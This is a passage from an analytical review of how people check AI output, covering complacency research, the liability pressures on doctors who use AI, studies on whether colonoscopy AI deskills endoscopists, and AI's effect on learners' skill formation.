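The lawyer needs an error rate to do the calculation, and she has to estimate it from summaries she has already checked. Overestimating it is the less harmful mistake, since an unnecessary check wastes at most 3 minutes. If she thinks the AI is almost perfect when it is wrong in 2% of briefs, each skipped check loses her an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 6,000 − 3 = 57 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* therefore recommends being wrong "in the paranoid direction".

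### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The lawyer may not keep catching half the errors as they become rarer. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Similarly, a lawyer who has just read 200 correct summaries will probably read the next one less carefully.

If she now catches only a tenth of the errors, the break-even error rate rises from 5% to 25% for memos, and from 0.1% to 0.5% for briefs. Suppose the AI is wrong in 0.3% of briefs. A check that catches half of the errors saves 9 minutes on average, but one that catches a tenth saves only 1.8 minutes, which is less than the check takes. A lawyer who realised how badly she was checking would have good reason to stop, unless she could find a better way to check. Trying harder may not be enough. In one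 study, nurses and nursing students made mistakes after seeing misleading AI predictions. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) attributes these mistakes to a change in how people thought rather than to a lack of effort.

Rare errors also make it hard to learn that checking is worthwhile. Suppose the AI is wrong in 0.2% of briefs, twice the original break-even rate, and the lawyer catches half of its errors. After 1,000 checks, or 50 hours of work, there is still a 37% chance that she has found no errors. In that case, she could reasonably conclude that she had been wasting her time.

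### Whether low monitoring is complacency

Psychologists who study automation call poor monitoring of a reliable system "complacency", which implies that the person is at fault. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained complacency by where people direct their attention. It occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. For example, a pilot steering by hand may rarely look at an engine display that a computer is also monitoring, and so miss a failure. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. They thought automation bias overlapped with complacency, because people who accept a system's bad advice have often paid too little attention to the evidence against it.

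Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor instruments, objected that missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. An operator can't watch several displays at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. In his view, she is at fault only if she checks a display less often than is optimal given her other tasks. Suppose an engine warning stays on the screen for 10 seconds, and a pilot's other tasks let her glance at it once every 30 seconds. Even a conscientious pilot will miss two warnings out of three.

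To apply Moray's test, researchers must first work out the optimal rate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Unlike in the lawyer's calculation, the best strategy in this model does not depend on how reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently, which supports the charge of complacency. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should presumably have grown as they got used to a system that worked. The researchers concluded that their results were inconsistent with complacency.

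Parasuraman and Manzey explain where people direct their attention, while Moray asked whether they should direct it elsewhere. The answer affects what a hospital should change. If a radiologist checks the AI's work less often than is best for her workload, she could improve by checking it more. But if she already divides her attention as well as anyone could, telling her to be more vigilant will only make her miss something else, and the hospital would do better to give her fewer scans.

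### Whether better AI makes people try less

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how AI quality affects people's effort. In his model, a recruiter sees an AI's signal about a job candidate and can either act on it or investigate to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. If the effort of investigating is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a correct decision, she should investigate candidates whose chance of being good is between 10% and 90%, and follow the AI on the rest. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so she investigates less, and her decisions can become less accurate overall.

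In the model, investigating always gives the right answer, so underrating the AI never makes decisions worse because it only leads the recruiter to investigate more. Real recruiters make mistakes even when they try, so underrating the AI can make their decisions worse.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 résumés each and decide whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an international survey that had measured adults' maths skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them roughly how accurate theirs was. The recruiters practised on 12 résumés with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback. The table gives his estimates for those 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

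| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per résumé | Share of AI recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds | – |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds | 53% |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds | 74% |
| 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent clearly longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI. But those with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the main effect was that the weaker AI made people work longer. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to reveal parts of a résumé, didn't differ clearly between the two AI groups. Their shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a score that also took account of their confidence, but this result was only borderline statistically significant.

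Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it. On this view, they interfered too much. He also notes that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". He doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

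The gain from the weaker AI came mostly from experienced recruiters. But the perfect AI raised their accuracy by only 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua argues that experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which helped when the AI was often wrong and hurt when it was always right.

Dell'Acqua tested the recruiters without AI only at the start of the experiment, so he couldn't have detected a loss of skill. Yet Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage Collins quotes, that those with high-quality AI became "less skilled in their own judgment".

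Low effort doesn't by itself show that people trust an AI too much. Dell'Acqua offered recruiters a bonus of at most $20 for accuracy, so they had little to lose by working quickly. *Counting the Bandages* raises the same problem about a different experiment, in which consultants with an AI worked faster but made more mistakes on a task the AI handled badly. The consultants may have overestimated the AI, but people who knew its error rate would also have checked little if the stakes were low. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying the stakes or telling participants the AI's error rate on the task.

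### What workers say about their own checking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically about 59% of them. By this they mostly meant setting clear goals, checking the AI's answers and adapting them.

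People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task were more likely to report it, with odds about 30% higher per point, and so were people who were more confident in their ability to evaluate the AI's answer. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for these task-specific ratings. This fits the checking calculation, in which the lawyer needs to know how often the AI gets this kind of summary wrong, and its average error rate on other tasks is irrelevant.

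The reasons people gave for *not* thinking critically also match the terms of the calculation:

- **Chance of error:** 83 participants trusted the AI with the task.
- **Chance of catching it:** 58 had difficulty inspecting the answer, for example because they didn't know the subject.
- **Loss:** 55 thought the task was trivial.
- **Cost:** 44 lacked time.

Another 11 said that checking wasn't part of their job. One of them wrote marketing copy that a different team verified.

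The survey measured what people remembered and were willing to report. Someone who accepted an answer without thinking may not have noticed doing so, and participants sometimes confused using less effort with thinking less critically. The correlation with confidence also doesn't show which causes the other. Confident people may check less, but people who check less also find fewer mistakes, which keeps them confident.

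The researchers didn't test anyone's skill or record whether the finished work was right, but Al-Sibai (2025), in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, reported the survey as evidence of lost skill. The warning she quotes from the paper, that automation can leave users "atrophied and unprepared", is Bainbridge's argument from 1983, which the survey didn't test.

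### Workload, instructions and the law

A heavy workload can lead people to defer to an AI even when they don't trust it much and have the skill to judge it, because checking takes time they need for other work. If the lawyer is so busy that each minute of checking means giving up two minutes' worth of other work, her break-even error rate for memos doubles to 10%. One sales representative in Lee and colleagues' survey had little time to think about the AI's output because they had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job.

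Employers can also make the decision for their staff. In MASAI, for example, the screening programme used the AI's sorting to decide when to do without a second reader, so radiologists did not make that choice. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the law professor Brian Sheppard lists "whether to direct your doctors to follow a certain workflow" among the decisions hospitals face. There is little evidence on how often employers tell staff to accept an AI's output, since most experiments on reliance study individuals who are free to reject it.

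The evidence on liability is better, at least from mock jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, people showed no similar leniency toward doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

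Legal scholars had expected liability to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. These results suggest that liability may instead encourage doctors to follow AI, but the results come from a country where jurors often decide such cases. Court-appointed experts decide liability in some other legal systems, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

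The radiology researcher Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had missed a brain bleed without using AI. That share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

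Suppose an AI flags a bleed and the radiologist is fairly sure it is a false alarm. If she overrules the AI and misses a bleed, a jury will probably be harsher than if she had never used it, whereas wrongly going along with it may only lead to an unnecessary follow-up scan. She therefore has a legal reason to defer even when she trusts her own reading more. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, some physicians feared legal trouble if their assessments departed from an AI's. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes how this pressure could grow if using AI becomes part of the standard of care, since doctors might then be liable for ignoring it.

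Liability can also encourage checking. In a later experiment by Bernstein's team with nearly 300 mock jurors, about 75% found that a radiologist had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's feedback. The figure was 53% if she read it twice and made the same mistake. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that reading scans twice will take longer but reduce liability. A radiologist who wants to protect herself therefore has reason to record a separate reading, but also to avoid disagreeing with the AI in her final one.

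Real jurors hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate together, so the percentages may not carry over to trials. The percentages may also change as people get used to AI. Bernstein told Penn State that perceptions of AI, and their effect on liability, are "evolving quickly along with the technology".

### When somebody else bears the loss

In her calculation for the court brief, the lawyer counted all the damage an error would do, but most of it would fall on her client. Suppose she bears a tenth of it, through a lost fee and a worse reputation. Her own loss is 600 minutes instead of 6,000, so her break-even error rate is 3 ÷ (0.5 × 600), or 1%, while her client's is still 0.1%. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of briefs, a 3-minute check prevents damage worth 15 minutes on average, so the client would want her to do it. But the check would save the lawyer herself only 1.5 minutes, so it is in her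 interest to skip it.

A lawyer could know an AI's error rate perfectly and be good at finding its mistakes, and still check its work less than her client would want. Even so, the client may be better off than before the AI improved. For example, if the AI used to make errors in 3% of briefs and the lawyer's checks halved that, 1.5% went to court with an error. If the AI now makes errors in only 0.5% of briefs and she no longer checks them, that 0.5% goes to court. Checking would reduce it to 0.25%.

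Doctors and patients have the same conflict of interest. Malpractice law can reduce it by making doctors bear more of the loss, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that this works poorly when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. In the brain-bleed case, half of the jurors sided with the patient if the AI had also missed the bleed. The share fell to a third when jurors learned how rarely the AI's "no bleed" results were wrong. The radiologist therefore has less reason to check an AI with a good record, both because it is less likely to be wrong and because she is less likely to be liable if it is.

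The calculation also leaves out the practice people get from checking. If the radiologist reads scans less well in ten years because she stopped checking the AI, much of the harm will fall on future patients. She has even less reason to take that into account when deciding whether to spend three minutes on today's scan.

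## Whether experienced professionals lose skills they stop using

Most of the evidence on whether AI erodes experienced doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy. Researchers in that field already have a standard measure of doctors' performance, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one precancerous growth.

### How a skill fades

People find knowledge harder to retrieve the longer they go without using it, as Bainbridge pointed out about plant operators. They also get less practice at noticing things for themselves when software notices them first. An endoscopist who spots a faint growth, removes it and reads the laboratory's report learns a little about what such growths look like. If software draws a box around the growth first, she still sees it and gets the report, but she gets no practice at spotting it.

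During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist steers a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, looks for growths as she slowly withdraws it, and decides what each growth is and whether to remove it. Detection software helps only with spotting growths. She still steers the camera as often as before, so her manual skill should last even if she gets worse at spotting growths.

Skills may also differ in how long they last without practice. Most adults can ride a bicycle after years off one, but few could work through a tax form from memory after the same gap. Reasoning that depends on knowing which step comes next is more like the tax form. Visual skills are harder to classify. An endoscopist might recognise a typical growth for the rest of her life, yet soon stop searching every fold of the bowel if she has got used to waiting for the AI to mark growths with a box.

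Professionals who practise one part of a job less may also get more practice at another. In a letter to a medical journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". They suggest that when software watches for growths, an endoscopist might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and telling dangerous growths from harmless ones. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

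### The Polish colonoscopy study

The letter responded to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres installed detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors had its help on some days and not on others.

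The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before it was installed with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation so the doctors could get used to the software. Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

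The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, was almost the same, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they suggest that any growths the doctors missed were mostly less dangerous.

The drop was also very uneven. Rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres that started highest, and by roughly 1 and 4 at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may be responsible, since a centre will tend to do worse after an unusually good few months. That could explain why rates fell most at the best centres, but not why the average fell, because the researchers hadn't picked the centres for their good results.

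The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose drop could easily be chance. The women did about a quarter of the later examinations but account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Nobody has explained this difference, and it may have more to do with where they worked or which patients they saw than with their sex. Because the result depends so heavily on five people, it is a shaky basis for estimating how AI affects endoscopists in general.

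Bhuta, a gastroenterologist, told The Hospitalist that his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a dataset. He is probably right, because the average doctor in the study did only about 42 unaided examinations before the AI was installed and 34 after. With so few, an individual's rate could easily move by ten points with no change in skill.

Reactions to the study were stronger than its design supports. Omer Ahmad of University College London called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. In their reply to letters from van de Sande and others, Budzyń, Romańczyk and co-author Yuichi Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

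### Other explanations for the drop

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of similar endoscopists who worked through the same months without ever using AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

Patients in the later group were slightly younger (median age 59 rather than 62), which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, but for age they only distinguished patients over 60 from those under 60. They also didn't know why the doctor had ordered the examination for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remain.

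The adenoma counts weakly suggest that she is right. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number found stayed at 1.9. An endoscopist who starts overlooking growths should also find fewer of them in patients who have several, so that average should have fallen. A steady average is what one would expect if fewer of the later patients had adenomas at all, though the margin of error is too wide to rule out a real decline in the doctors' performance.

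The study also compared autumn with winter. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening colonoscopy programme, and the centres used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer growths simply because they were tired or hurried.

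This is possible, but the doctors may not have been much busier, because the extra examinations partly replaced screening ones, which the study didn't count. The suspension matters at least as much because it may have changed which patients were examined. Zhou regrets that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel wall while removing the scope. A shorter time would have suggested that the doctors were rushing.

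Even on days with AI, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 points in earlier randomised trials. If the software had added that much and nothing else had changed, the rate on those days should have been about 36%. Either the software did little in these clinics, or something lowered detection on all days, with or without it. Different patients or a general loss of skill could explain a drop on all days, but a lapse of attention confined to the days without AI could not.

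Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same figures may overstate the benefit of AI. The second period alone shows 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, but part of that gain would be illusory if using AI had worsened the doctors' unaided work. They think the same effect may have inflated the benefit in randomised trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison groups had been using AI.

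### Reduced attention and lost ability

If the drop in adenoma detection is real and AI caused it, the doctors may have lost some of their ability to see adenomas, or they may have kept it but looked less carefully. Patients are no better off either way, but the remedies differ. Doctors who have lost the ability need retraining, while those who stopped looking carefully may only need a reason to start again.

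Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the explanation that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that users wait for the software's cues instead of searching systematically. But Troya's team observed this effect while endoscopists were using the software, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit persists when they work without it.

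Brief use of AI can reduce people's effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports randomised trials in which people gave up sooner and did worse on their own after a short time with an AI, too short for them to have forgotten how to do something.

The amount that the Polish doctors kept practising also makes a change of habit more believable than loss through disuse. They did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. They did 734 with AI, or about 39 each, plus some of those that the researchers excluded. It would be surprising if a few dozen assisted examinations had undone a doctor's experience of more than 2,000 unaided ones. Osmani similarly asked whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months.

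### Longer studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so the doctors kept working both with and without it. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients matched on their characteristics, half examined with AI and half without.

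The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running tally that shows whether results are drifting above or below a target. They divided the doctors into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived, and low detectors. Both groups improved when using AI. When working without it, the high detectors also improved, the low detectors stayed about the same, and no doctor's detection appeared to decline.

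In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, Henry and East (2026) point out that the study's supplementary data show doctors finding more large adenomas, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate, in the group examined without AI. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a misleading measure of skill, since a doctor could raise it by finding tiny growths while missing dangerous ones.

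In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team says the numbers were small: 16 cancers with AI and 31 without, and 72 high-grade adenomas with AI and 79 without. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so a doctor is unlikely to need AI to see them, or to miss them because of it. The team therefore thinks the two groups of patients differed in a way the matching didn't account for.

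The percentages in the reply don't quite match its counts. It gives the rate of high-grade adenomas without AI as 4.6%, but 79 out of 2,356 patients is 3.4%. Similarly, 31 cancers would be 1.3% of patients, not 1.8%. If the counts are right, there was almost no difference in high-grade adenomas, and the difference in cancers was smaller than reported, though still hard to attribute to chance.

If the reply's claim about the patients is correct, it also weakens the main result. Patients in the rooms without AI may have had more growths to find, which would have made the doctors' unaided work look better than it was. But this imbalance could have hidden a decline only if it grew over the three years, and there is no particular reason to think it did.

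The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. It also mentions that some of the researchers developed the software. It wrongly places the drop in the Polish study mainly among less experienced endoscopists. That study included none, so inexperience can't explain its worse result.

In a third study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian endoscopists perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory report. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

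The six experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% afterwards. Half of them got worse and the other half improved. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for the patients' characteristics, their last rate was about the same as their first. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that there was neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

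Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' final rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%. That range rules out a large lasting loss but not a moderate one.

### What could reconcile the studies

The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the research on deskilling as inconsistent. The results do conflict, but the researchers also tested different things.

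| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centres in Poland | One centre in Japan | Three clinics in Norway |
| Length | Six months | Three years | Three and a half years |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days between those with AI | In rooms without AI, throughout | After the AI had gone |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (experienced doctors) |

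Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. If AI makes people less attentive until they stop using it altogether, both results could be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did about 180 examinations each with AI, several times as many as the Polish doctors, and showed no clear loss afterwards, which is further evidence against lost ability.

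Timing can't explain why the Polish and Japanese studies differ, because doctors in both alternated between working with and without AI. The doctors' starting level can't explain it either, because the doctors who were best at detection improved most in Japan, while the best centres declined most in Poland.

The length of the studies might explain their different results. A doctor's attention could dip in her first months with the software and recover as she learns its limits, and a three-year trend might not show the dip. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. If ordinary experience would have added 4 points to their detection rate and AI took away 3, researchers would see a small improvement and report no deskilling. The Norwegian study acknowledges the same weakness.

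How much the doctors relied on the software may also matter. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some of them disliked it. A doctor who ignores the software's boxes still searches for herself, so she wouldn't lose the skill through disuse.

The simplest explanation is that the drop in the Polish study came mostly from chance and a change in patients. If AI did contribute, it more likely reduced the doctors' attention than their ability. The three studies don't show that experienced doctors are safe from deskilling, because the doctors in them either kept working without AI or went back to doing so fairly soon. Nobody has yet tested endoscopists who have used AI for every patient for ten years.

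### Radiology and pathology

Researchers in other specialties have mostly studied how doctors behave with AI, which leaves open how well they would do without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs over twelve years at a large hospital system. In the first year with AI, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but their disagreement then fell sharply. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped questioning it.

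There is even less evidence from other areas of imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, finds no direct evidence of deskilling among them. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a case study at a Swedish hospital, leaves the question of whether and how much radiology staff lose skills to later research. In pathology, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* examines whether wrong predictions mislead pathologists during diagnosis, not whether their skills decline over time.

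Some doctors might even improve from using AI. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had practised with AI later did better without it than people who had practised alone. The Japanese team thinks something similar may have happened to its high detectors.

### Pilots and accountants

Other professions have had automation for much longer. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), research by Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation left airline pilots' manual skills largely intact but made them worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

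This pattern fits the examples of the bicycle and the tax form, but the evidence on manual skill is mixed. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a different aviation study, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that too much automation had made pilots worse at flying by hand. Perhaps manual skill lasts well but not forever, and how much of it pilots keep depends on how often they take the controls.

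If Casner's result carries over to medicine, a doctor would keep her manual skills but become worse at noticing that the AI had failed, which is the skill she needs to supervise it. This would be worse than a general decline, partly because she would still seem competent in any procedure that went normally, so the loss would be easy to overlook. But finding a polyp is a visual search, which is not much like flying by hand or diagnosing a failed instrument. The pilot results are therefore better evidence about how a doctor would decide what to do when her system breaks down than about the Polish detection rates.

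The accountants in Tapani Rinta-Kahila's 2018 study are a clearer case of lost ability. According to Lenharo, they had forgotten routine tasks by the time they lost their automated system. Inattention can't easily explain that, since someone who is merely careless still knows how to do the work. The accountants had also gone far longer without practice than the Polish endoscopists, who never stopped doing unaided examinations.

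However, this evidence comes from only one group of accountants, and their tasks consisted of steps a person has to remember, the kind of knowledge that should fade fastest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that meta-analyses of earlier technologies, on balance, provide evidence against deskilling. The accountants' experience shows that experienced people can lose a skill to automation, but not how often this happens.

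### Law, software and surveys of worry

Software engineers have taken up AI about as thoroughly as any profession, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found only industry data on the code that people produce and engineers' own reports. Data on code can't separate the engineer's skill from the model's, and engineers who finish their work faster with AI may not notice what they have forgotten. Lenharo describes a randomised trial in which 52 engineers took a quiz after a coding task, but it tested whether they had learned something new, not whether they had lost an old skill.

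Rinta-Kahila expects trouble in the next generation of lawyers if AI does the basic tasks on which junior lawyers used to learn. This forecast concerns people who never acquire the skill, rather than experienced lawyers who might lose it. Researchers could quite easily test an experienced lawyer who has let a chatbot do her research for five years. They could give her an unfamiliar legal question and no chatbot, then compare her answer with one she wrote before she started using AI.

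Surveys of clinicians' worries about skill loss are much easier to find. Passive Income MD's *AI Is Changing How Physicians Think. Here's What to Do About It* cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 88% of physicians had some concern about skill loss and 70% were worried about current students and residents in particular. The Association of American Medical Colleges mentions an industry survey in which nearly 75% of clinicians worried about deskilling, but adds that there is little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause it on a wide scale.

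These surveys are useful for predicting whether doctors would welcome rules that protect their skills, but they are poor evidence that doctors have lost skills. Many doctors probably read about the Polish study in the news, and they could say they were worried without having used AI themselves.

### What a decisive study would measure

The Polish researchers call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works periods with and without AI in random order. These would be much better than a before-and-after comparison, but some of the doctors should also go without AI throughout. Otherwise a change in the patients, or three more years of experience, could still be mistaken for an effect of the software. Earlier colonoscopy trials randomised patients, which shows whether AI helps during the examination itself. To find out how AI affects doctors' own skills, researchers have to randomise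 the doctors or their hospitals.

The trial would need about 1,700 unaided colonoscopies from each group in each period, or nearly 7,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% beyond any change among doctors without AI. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 28,000. The real numbers would be higher because doctors differ from one another. Four Polish centres could not supply that many colonoscopies, but a health system like the US veterans' hospitals could, since its data on AI devices covered more than 334,000.

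Detection rates alone wouldn't show whether doctors had lost ability or were paying less attention. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing people after assistance ends, and notes that the Polish study doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. Researchers could keep changes in patients from affecting the result by having every doctor search the same recorded colonoscopies for adenomas whose positions are already known.

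The researchers could then repeat the test after telling the doctors that someone will review every miss. If their scores return to the old level at once, they had stopped looking carefully. If the scores recover only after weeks of practice, they had lost some ability. Recordings can't test how well a doctor steers the camera or exposes the bowel wall, so the trial would also need real examinations, with withdrawal times recorded. It should count advanced adenomas separately and include sessile serrated lesions, a flatter kind of growth that the Polish study left out. Levartovsky and Kopylov are particularly worried about these lesions, and the Polish researchers agree that any loss of skill might be greater for them because they take more effort to spot.

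The trial should last for years, since the accountants had more than a decade to lose their skills. It also needs a record of how well the doctors worked before they had AI. In a hospital where everyone already uses the software, researchers can switch it off and measure how the doctors perform without it, but they can't find out how good the doctors used to be unless such a record exists.

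## Whether learners who use AI acquire the skill

A resident who has had AI since her first day has no earlier level of unaided skill to compare with her current one. To find out whether residents like her are learning, researchers have to compare them with similar residents who trained without AI, and test both groups without it.

### Assisted performance and learning

Suppose the resident works with an AI that is right on 90% of scans, and the reports she writes with it are also right on 90%. Her supervisor can't tell from the reports whether she would manage 85% alone or 55%. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does a task while practising it, from learning, a lasting change in what that person can do. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that either can improve without the other. Practice that feels harder often leads to more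 lasting learning, a pattern psychologists call "desirable difficulties".

Like an endoscopist whose software draws a box around each growth, a resident gets less practice at spotting lesions if the AI marks them first. The biopsy result then tests the AI's judgment more than hers. She also makes fewer mistakes, so she has fewer to learn from and looks like a quick learner.

AI can help or harm learning, depending on which part of the work it takes over, because some work teaches little. For example, a resident who spends half an hour looking for the right page of a textbook learns little from the search, and an AI that found the page would give her more time to read it.

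*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research by Beane (2019) on the same problem in robotic surgery, where the expert surgeon controls the operation from a console. Operations needed trainees less, so the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to practise.

### What learners can do once the AI is gone

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All participants had up to 35 minutes and instructions to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had used.

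The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which would put the other group nearer 65%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

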